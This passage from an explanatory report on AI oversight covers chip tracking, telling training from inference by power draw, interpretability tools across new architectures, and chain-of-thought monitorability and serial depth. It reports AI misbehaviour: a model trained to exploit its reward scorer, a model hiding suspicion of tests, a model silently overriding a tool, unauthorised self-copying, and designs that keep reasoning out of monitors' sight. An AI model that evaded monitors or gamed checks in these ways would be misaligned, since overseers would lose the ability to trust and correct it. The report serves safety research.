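The Chip Security Act, another bill in the defence package, would require a way to track advanced chips. The draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

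A signal-based check can use timing to show that a chip is within a certain distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within 4 milliseconds of the message being sent proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the server. Network delays also slow the answer, so a late one doesn't show that the chip is far away. The check works the same way whether the chip is running a transformer, running a looped model or idle.

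In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. His account makes it less likely that the technology is infeasible, but it doesn't show how reliably a system would work across hundreds of thousands of chips.

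A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet. The remote-access rule tries to close this gap. It aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### Usage metering

A meter would record and report the total work a chip does. Its readings could replace a company's own estimate of how long its chips ran and how busy they were, which is the weakest part of a hardware-based count of training compute. They could also show how much of a data centre's capacity went to customers covered by the November rule.

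Counting a chip's FLOP doesn't depend on the model's architecture, but measuring how much AI the chip delivers is harder. When a Blackwell GPU writes tokens for one user, a FLOP meter would show the chip as nearly idle, while a meter of hours in use would show it as fully occupied. Neither meter can show whether the chip was training a model or running one. For long conversations with full attention, a regulator would probably need to record memory traffic as well.

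### Telling training from inference

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how large training runs keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while demand for inference rises and falls with user activity. Training chips also work in step, so their power use peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which these peaks left about 3 percent of power capacity spare, compared with 21 percent for inference.

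Inspectors could use such patterns without access to the software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports two earlier tests of programs that had learned from labelled examples to recognise AI training. One used the current drawn by a GPU and was 97 percent accurate on model families it had not seen. The other used the chip's internal measurements and was 98 percent accurate across nine types of GPU. Both did much worse on some disguised training unlike their examples, with detection as low as 43 percent in one case.

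Kimpson tried a method that needs no examples of training. A sensor clamped to an H200's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned only the patterns of the declared activities (reading prompts, writing tokens and sitting idle), then flagged any five-second stretch that looked different.

The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them by looking for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips.

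The results come from a single GPU and a small transformer with 168 million parameters, and the operator in the test didn't adapt to the detector. The method depends heavily on accurate recordings of the declared work. With some faulty recordings, the monitor missed training and raised no alarm on the declared work. Testing it with known training exposed only some of these failures. For whole data centres, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relies on simulated power data because the researchers had no real measurements.

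A new architecture would affect the two methods differently. Most designs still train in repeated steps that each end with an update to the parameters, so training would probably keep its repeating pattern after a change of mixer. Inference may change more. A text diffusion model, which revises 256 positions at once over many passes, could look unlike a model that writes one token at a time. A program trained on labelled transformers might classify it wrongly. Kimpson's monitor would probably raise an alarm, because it flagged every stretch of prompt reading when its recordings left that task out. Inspectors could then make new recordings, but they would need to do so each time an operator changed designs.

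Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear, because a reasoning model generates large numbers of answers during training, and generating them is inference. An agreement that banned training but allowed inference would need a rule for this work.

Other signals look less promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that traffic between the chips in a server can distinguish the two kinds of work, because both spread a model across several chips. It also rates the number of chips in use as a poor signal when the inspected party controls the whole data centre.

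The same report describes a check that depends more directly on the architecture. An operator would declare which chips hold a model's early layers and which hold its late ones, and special networking equipment would let data flow only from early to late. Training also needs data to flow from late to early, because it works backwards from the prediction error to adjust each layer. An ordinary transformer could still do inference if the equipment let the chosen token, a few bytes, return to the start. A looped transformer sends full vectors from its last repeated layer back to the first on every pass. If those layers were on different chips, the equipment would block inference, and an exemption for loops would reopen the path that training needs.

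## Interpretability tools and the architectures they were built on

Checks on chips can show how much a company computes, but not what its models have learned. Interpretability researchers try to find this out by examining the numbers that pass between a model's layers. If their tools worked only on ordinary transformers, a change of architecture could leave safety teams unable to inspect the newest models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have developed and tested these tools mostly on transformers that write one token at a time. However, the tools differ a great deal in how much they depend on attention.

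### What each tool reads

Attention-circuit analysis starts from the weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens. In "The cat slept", one head put 67 percent of its weight for "slept" on "cat". Researchers look for heads whose weights follow a rule. The best-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier appearance of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, so a model that has seen an unusual name once can complete it the next time. This analysis needs an explicit list of weights, so it depends on ordinary attention more than the other tools do.

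Linear attention never computes such a list, but an analyst can derive one. For KDA, the mixer in Kimi K3, rearranging the update rule gives the weight of an earlier token *i* in the output at token *t*:

$$w_{t,i}=\beta_i\,k_i^{\top}M_{i+1}M_{i+2}\cdots M_t\,q_t,\qquad M_j=D_j\,(I-\beta_j k_j k_j^{\top})$$

Each *M* is the effect of one later token, which fades the memory and partly overwrites whatever has a similar key. *I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Suppose a token writes to the memory at full strength, and a later one writes to the same key with a β of 0.5. Without fading, the first token's weight drops from 1 to 0.5. It would have stayed at 1 if the later token's key had been perpendicular. In ordinary attention, a later token can only shrink all earlier weights in the same proportion. The derived weights are exact, but explaining one of them may mean explaining thousands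 of later overwrites.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a layer's vectors. It needs only one vector per token at a known layer, so it doesn't matter which mixer produced the vector. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Sparse autoencoders also read the vectors between layers. They rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and ideally each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. The dictionary only approximates the model, and Barez and colleagues warn that finding no deception feature in it doesn't prove that the model has no mechanism for deception.

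Attribution graphs trace how features affect one another, and ultimately the answer, on a single prompt. To simplify the calculation, the method fixes the attention weights at their values for that prompt, so each token's contribution becomes a multiplication. In the "cat" example, "cat" contributed 6.7 (0.67 × 10) of the second output number, 7.9. The graph would show this contribution but not why the head gave "cat" a weight of 0.67. An analyst could fix KDA's derived weights in the same way, but the graph would then omit the fading rates and overwrites that produced them.

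Neuron-level analysis examines individual entries inside the feed-forward layers, after the step that sets negative entries to zero, instead of using a dictionary. The usual objection is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds instead that a small share of the neurons can account for a behaviour. If this holds widely, neuron-level analysis should still work well after a mixer change, because the feed-forward layers stay and researchers have no dictionary to retrain. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to analyse this way because every expert has its own neurons.

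### Turning vectors into text

The newest of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an Anthropic paper, build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other copy, cut off at the layer that the vector came from, tries to turn the description back into the vector. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as the fraction of variance explained:

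$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text. Full training raises the score to 0.6–0.8.

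The training does not require descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't.

The tool has still helped in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had fixed on the idea that this was the user's first language. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.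 The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. A false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent per description would flag about 5 percent of transcripts, so results just above that level are weak evidence. Better evidence is that the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations where the team rewrote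 the test prompts to look more realistic.

In the most demanding trial, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setup. The results also depended on the layer. The output of a natural language autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring flaws. The output of one trained two thirds of the way through did not, although it often mentioned the individual biases.

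### Tests on recurrent and hybrid models

Evidence that interpretability tools built for transformers can work on other architectures dates to 2024. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV, two designs without ordinary attention. The closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and a 3-billion-parameter transformer, both trained on the same text collection.

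- **Steering.** The researchers added a vector that pushes the model toward a behaviour. This changed the probability of the behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer.
- **Tuned lens.** This method trains a small correction for each layer, then scores the vocabulary from that layer's vector. In both designs, the predictions improved steadily with depth.
- **Probes.** The researchers trained the models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes trained only on easy prompts with "Alice" still recovered the right answers on hard "Bob" prompts, with a score above 70 percent where guessing gives 50.

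The recurrent models also have a state, which gave researchers something new to edit. Adding a vector to RWKV's state once, just before its answer, made the model write a story in French.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applied a standard circuit-analysis exercise to Mamba, studying how the model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Barez and colleagues say such adaptations have had varying success. All of this work concerned models without attention, whereas the leading open-weight hybrids of 2026 mix layers with and without it.

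Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how the two kinds divide the work. They used Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose linear layers are Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt held a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When the researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B short after different layers, it could find the answer only if they kept layer 19, an ordinary attention layer. This fits the earlier finding by Qiao and colleagues that attention does nearly all the long-range retrieval in hybrids. Zeng and colleagues then changed the three linear layers just before it:

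| Change to layers 16 to 18 | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove their linear attention | Every answer stays correct, but layer 19's attention to the right entry falls from 83 to 6 percent |
| Insert their output from a prompt about another key, at the last token only | The model gives the other prompt's answer in 99 percent of cases |
| Insert only their memory from the other prompt | The same, in 99 percent of cases |

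Inserting the output of any other group of linear layers had no effect. So layers 16 to 18 build the query, and layer 19 uses it to look up the answer. An analyst who studied only attention weights would see the lookup but miss the layers that determine what is looked up. Removing layers would also mislead the analyst, because later attention layers compensated and the answers stayed correct.

The same division of labour appeared in Granite. Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's query-building layers with Qwen's, using simple linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Retrieval accuracy was 92 percent in a 1-billion-parameter Granite model and 94 percent in a 7-billion one, compared with 1 and 0 percent without the layers. Putting the larger Granite model's layers into the larger Qwen model worked poorly, with 46 percent accuracy, compared with 35 percent without the layers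 and 75 percent with the originals. The task was artificial, with short dictionaries and one-token answers, and the study didn't include KDA.

### When the same layer runs many times

Interpretability software usually starts by attaching a recorder to each layer. A looped model runs the same layers several times, and each pass overwrites the previous recording. The software therefore keeps only the last pass and reports no error. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, so a standard recorder would save 48 of its 192 sets of vectors.

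Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, solved this by treating every run of a layer as a separate layer. They then applied a tool called the Jacobian lens to Ouro and to Huginn, with a 64-layer ordinary transformer for comparison. The lens estimates how a small change in the vector at step *v* would change the vector at a later target step *t*, averaged over 1,000 texts:

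$$J_v=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying a vector by this matrix carries it forward to the target, where the model's vocabulary scores turn it into words. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output gave only punctuation for the first three passes, but Wang and Reid got meaningful words from early passes by aiming a separate lens at the end of each pass. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", these lenses gave words for footwear in the first pass and "Italy" in the second, though the prompt never names Italy. In Huginn, a lens worked only within about two passes of its target.

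Editing the models also took new methods. Ouro is trained so that the vector at the end of every pass can be used to predict a word, and the next pass rebuilds its internal content from that vector. A change therefore lasted only if the researchers repeated it in every remaining pass. Huginn receives the original input again on each pass. When Wang and Reid replaced that input with one from a different question, as late as the twelfth of sixteen passes, the final answer changed to match the new question in all 30 trials.

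Which decoder works best can depend on the layer of the loop being read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* decoded Huginn's vectors on arithmetic problems in two ways. For the fourth repeated layer, scoring the vocabulary directly gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while passing the vector through the model's last two layers first gave digits. For the first repeated layer, direct scoring gave digits and the other method gave general words such as "answer". An auditor who used one decoder throughout could mistake readable content for noise.

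Loops also cause problems for other experiments. Removing a layer removes it from every pass, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) finds that fully looped models are less robust to such interventions than models that gained layers during training. Tracing an answer to training data is also harder, because all the passes share the same parameters. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) splits a training example's influence between passes, and finds that later passes matter more on hard problems.

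Reuse can also save work, because a lens for one pass can serve the others. Wang and Reid's lenses for Huginn's eighth and twelfth passes were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9991 out of 1. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that three of four looped models settled into a steady cycle in which each layer did nearly the same thing on every pass. The fourth, a smaller Ouro, kept drifting, and its behaviour changed once it ran for more passes than in training. A tool that works at four passes may therefore fail if an operator later chooses sixteen. All the looped models in these studies are small, so the results may not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

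Text diffusion models have been studied less. Many interpretability experiments edit a vector inside a model and check whether the next word changes, say from "yes" to "no". A diffusion model that revises 256 positions at once has no single next word, and Barez and colleagues conclude that many techniques don't directly apply to such models.

Changes to a model's components can also make interpretability harder. If an analyst edits a vector in a mixture-of-experts model, later layers may select different experts. The analyst then can't easily tell whether the edit itself or the change of experts altered the answer.

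### Methods, trained tools and findings

Whether interpretability work transfers depends on whether it is a method, a trained tool or a finding. A method is a procedure, such as training a probe. A trained tool is the result of applying a method to one model, such as a probe for its twentieth layer. A finding is a claim about a model, such as which layers build a query.

Trained tools transfer worst, even between two ordinary transformers. Suppose one model represents truth along the direction (1, 0), and another, trained from a different random start, represents it along (0, 1). A probe trained on the first model would output zero for the second model's truth direction. Trained tools transfer better between fine-tuned versions of the same model, because those versions start from the same parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their autoencoders transfer well between such versions,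 though they didn't study this carefully.

Findings from one model tend to hold for others in outline but not in detail. Claude Haiku 3.5 plans the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the second line of a couplet, and so does Opus 4.6. Replacing the vector that holds the plan made Haiku rhyme with "mouse" consistently. The same edit did nothing in Opus, where a gentler one worked about half the time. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, removing one group of linear layers cut retrieval accuracy to 6 percent. The 27-billion-parameter version spreads retrieval over five groups, and removing all five left accuracy at 100 percent.

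The table gives rough estimates, based on these cases, of how much a safety team must redo.

| | Fine-tuned version of the same model | Another ordinary transformer | Model with a new mixer or a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Almost nothing | Under 10 percent, mainly choosing which layers to read | Under 10 percent for probes with a new mixer, perhaps half for tools that trace attention or loops |
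| Trained tools | A quick check, sometimes more training | All | All |
| Findings | Spot checks | Retest all, expecting outlines to hold and locations to change | Retest all, and study the new part from scratch |

Most of this work is therefore needed for every new model, whatever its architecture. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the main training stage of a natural language autoencoder took 16 H100 GPUs a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the process could be too slow and expensive for the largest models. But compute is probably a smaller problem than finding the time and people to retest findings before a release. Even a hundred times as many GPU-hours would be about 1 percent of what a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes on H100s running at half their peak speed. A new architecture adds to the retesting work.

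### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved and investigators needed to know what was happening inside the model. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team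 described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The change makes Anthropic's toolkit less dependent on architecture, since tools that describe vectors can be used whichever mixer produced them. It also means less work on how information moves between tokens, which is what a new mixer changes. Loops would make text-based monitoring take more compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing one layer across a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. If the model runs that layer four times, describing every pass would take about 20 million.

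The last table sets the tools against the four kinds of change. Its final column is mostly guesswork.

| Tool | Component change | Mixer change | Depth change | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-circuit analysis | Works, but sparse attention adds a selection step to explain | Works on the remaining attention layers; linear layers need derived weights | Needs separate weights for each pass | Probably nothing to read |
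| Probes | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain and choose a pass | Retrain, if the model has comparable vectors |
| Sparse autoencoders | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain, perhaps for each pass | Retrain, if the model has comparable vectors |
| Attribution graphs | Must also account for the choice of experts | Need new rules for linear layers | Must treat each pass as separate layers | Rebuild |
| Neuron-level analysis | Works, with more neurons to cover in mixtures of experts | Works on feed-forward layers | Must track each neuron on every pass | Works only if the model has similar units |
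| Natural language autoencoders | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain and choose a layer and pass | Unclear, since the tool is a copy of the model |

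## Reading a model's written reasoning as a safety check

When a model writes out its reasoning, safety teams can skip much of the work of decoding vectors. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second AI model reads that text and checks it for signs of cheating, deception or misuse. The method needs no retraining when a developer changes a mixer, but it works only if the important reasoning passes through the text. The main argument that the reasoning does pass through the text depends on the transformer's architecture.

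### Why a transformer has to write things down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, take advanced planning. Planning needs working memory, a place to store and build on intermediate results. In a transformer, a sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to use the written text as that memory.

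As a transformer processes a token, results move from early layers to late ones. Attention also carries results between tokens, so what layer 15 worked out for "cat" can reach layer 15 of "slept". A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only through the word the model chooses and then reads again. The longest chain of hidden reasoning is therefore one pass through the layers, however long the text gets.

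This guarantee covers only reasoning too long for one trip through the network. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, can't be solved in a few dependent steps, no matter how many steps run in parallel. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the safety group Redwood Research expects the same of many dangerous projects, such as an AI system setting up an unauthorised copy of itself, because the system would have to develop a plan and revise it. The theory doesn't establish how many steps any real project takes, and some harmful acts need very little reasoning.

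Models also tend to write down reasoning they could have done internally. This tendency helps monitors, but further training can weaken it, whereas the need to write down other reasoning comes from the architecture.

OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* tested how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. In some tests the researchers changed the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. Others used problems with only a few possible solution methods, or coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A design that moves some reasoning out of the text could therefore make monitoring worse well before models no longer need to write out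 their reasoning.

### Counting hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure hidden reasoning by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps a model can compute between readable points. Each step is a tiny operation on one or two numbers that needs the result of the step before. They count the steps in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because pairs of numbers can be added at the same time. Counting operations instead of layers means researchers don't have to agree on what a layer is.

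Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. This is 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, and doubling the text adds only eight steps. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter version reaches 11,662.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Under Redwood's version, NLS depth, an output counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. The developer must not have added new kinds of output since, or retrained the model to treat its words as some other kind of data. Reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify an output, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Redwood chose this so that a company could work out the depth before training. A low NLS depth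 therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through words, but not that anyone can understand them.

For an ordinary transformer, the measure is roughly:

$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each token's vector, *S* is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood's detailed count is 1,954. Google DeepMind's figure for the same model is 4,490, more than twice as high, mainly because Redwood allows each operation to do more. Ratios are informative only between figures from the same measure.

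A model with 20 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a limit of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 20 × (40 + 15 + 17) = 1,440 in one pass. Suppose a task needs a chain of 5,000 dependent steps.

| Version of the model | Hidden depth | Fewest words it must write before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,440 | 3 |
| Looped, all layers run three times | 4,320 | 1 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps without words | 1,440,000 | 0 |

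The plain model needs at least four passes, and each pass before the last produces a word, so it must write at least three words along the way. A monitor could learn very little from three words. Real models need many more because they use their depth far less efficiently than the best possible circuit. The architectural argument is therefore strongest for tasks that need many times more steps than one pass allows, and it gives little protection for tasks just above that limit.

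### How fast depth is growing

Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Redwood found that the depth of open-weight models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep increasing parameters and training text together, depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds an NLS depth of 17,000.

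Running a whole model twice per token equals about three and a half years of growth on that trend, and a thousand latent steps would equal about 34 years.

The counts can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines, which add about 12,200 steps. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any dangerous reasoning, and Redwood calls the result a flaw in its definition. It is also unclear whether mixture-of-experts designs lower depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for a dense model with about as many active parameters, and concluded that the design probably lowers depth. But Engels and colleagues calculated 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger dense version.

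### The recurrent state in hybrids

Kimi K3 carries a hidden state from token to token, which looks like the kind of private memory that the argument rules out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of a general recurrent layer as growing with the length of the text, because each token's update depends on the previous one, so a million tokens add at least a million steps.

Redwood reaches a much lower figure for Mamba and for K3's mixer, KDA, because their updates don't have to be computed one after another. KDA's update amounts to multiplying 128 × 128 matrices, and the product is the same however the multiplications are grouped. A circuit can therefore combine a million matrices in pairs over 20 rounds. Each round takes about eight steps, so a layer takes roughly 160, while ordinary attention needs about 20 to add up a million tokens. The two papers are consistent because the larger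 figure is an upper bound that also has to cover recurrent networks without this shortcut.

Redwood therefore calls K3's increase in depth moderate and somewhat concerning. K3 is the only recent exception to the slow growth in depth among open-weight models. Redwood is less worried by K3 than it would be by a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers. K3's state also passes only from one layer to the same layer at the next token, so a conclusion reached in the last layer still has to become a word before the first layer can use it.

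In some looped models, hidden results can return to the start of the loop without becoming words. This can happen when later passes overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones, as in Huginn's memory-saving version, because the first pass on a new token can then read what the last pass wrote for an older token. Depth therefore grows with every token. In the example above, it could reach about 4.3 million after a thousand tokens instead of staying at 4,320. A safety team could not detect this from the number of passes alone.

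| Design | What sets the longest stretch without readable text | Increase over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba or KDA layers | One pass, with deeper layers | Moderate |
| Looped transformer | The number of passes | In proportion to the passes |
| Looped transformer with a shared cache | Passes and tokens together | Very large |
| Latent reasoning | The number of steps without words | In proportion to the steps |
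| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | One pass | Small |
| Long-term memory stored as vectors | The longest chain of stored memories | No fixed limit |

### What the DiffusionGemma tests found

DiffusionGemma's depth depends on whether the vectors it passes between revisions count as readable. If they don't, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of up to 608,016 at the maximum number of passes, which is 28.6 times that of its ordinary counterpart, Gemma 4 26B A4B. At the usual number of passes, the depth would be about seven to ten times Gemma 4's. If the vectors do count as readable, the depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

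To find out which figure applies, the researchers restricted the candidate words each vector could blend, either to those with a probability above 3 percent or to the eight most likely. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. On 800 real user prompts, more than 85 percent of the words above the 3 percent line matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the finished text, even in the first passes. Most of the hidden information consisted of guesses about the answer. With the eight-word limit, the researchers couldn't explain many of the words, especially in late passes, and couldn't rule out that these carried some reasoning.

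DiffusionGemma was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 on OpenAI's tests. Two details affect how far to trust this result. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which should have made it harder to monitor. But the model finished each block of a long answer before starting the next, so much of its reasoning still passed through finished text.

Readable text doesn't always show how the model produced it. In one exercise, researchers asked for a number sequence in which the word "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The answer depended on that step, but it appeared only in the intermediate versions, so a monitor for such models may need to read those as well as the finished text.

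Redwood still classifies DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because the vectors are not words. It also doubts that interpretability tools can fully replace written reasoning, and expects them to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues agree that their result may not carry over to models with other designs or much more reinforcement learning. Their tests are better evidence about DiffusionGemma itself than Redwood's cruder rule, but a developer can run them only after building the model. A developer can apply the rule while it is still possible to choose another design.

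### The dispute over Astra

The question became public when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used looping. The next day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Red Alert* that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. He pointed to a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI itself said better monitoring might have prevented the incident.

OpenAI confirmed part of the criticism in Astra's system card, its safety report on the model. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay on the card, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially less effective for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could do more without writing anything down and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI attributed the drop to greater general capability, and said that neither architectural changes nor direct training pressure on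 the chain of thought had caused it. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that this explanation would be worse news than a bad architecture, because a company can abandon an architecture, but if greater capability is the cause, every more capable model would be harder to monitor.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which rules out anything like the latent model in the example above. It is hard to conclude more from his reply because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Redwood suggests that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the trend of 1.22-fold growth a year, that would be between three and six years of growth in one release.

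Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has also warned against a race that leads to unmonitorable models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after Astra's release, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

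OpenAI's own tests found that Astra is harder to monitor, as critics said. It is still unclear whether looping caused this. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from architecture but doesn't claim to have shown one. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the same tests on a version of Astra trained without the loop, if it has one.

### Better pretraining also hides reasoning

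Architecture is only part of the explanation for differences in monitorability, according to OpenAI's November study. As proxies for monitorability, OpenAI measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what the chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did the unnamed architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

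This fits the depth calculations if depth is treated as an upper limit. The architecture limits how many dependent steps a model can do in one pass, and pretraining affects how much of that limit the model uses. A laboratory that kept the standard transformer forever would still lose some monitorability as its models improved, until they reached the limit. Adding a loop raises the limit, so better pretraining can then increase the number of steps further.

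draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with better perplexity can do more work without writing it down, and that architecture can add to the effect. The post asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has. In late November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared safety metric and released some of OpenAI's own figures, although these help competitors judge its progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If the link holds, the same number would also give some warning of how much reasoning a model can leave out of its text. It would miss much of what a loop contributes, because small looped models predict text worse than their depth would suggest.

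Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also in models without this problem. The training encourages useful written reasoning but can't make it necessary again, so it would offer weaker assurance for a model with a thousand latent steps than for an ordinary transformer.

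### What companies and regulators have done

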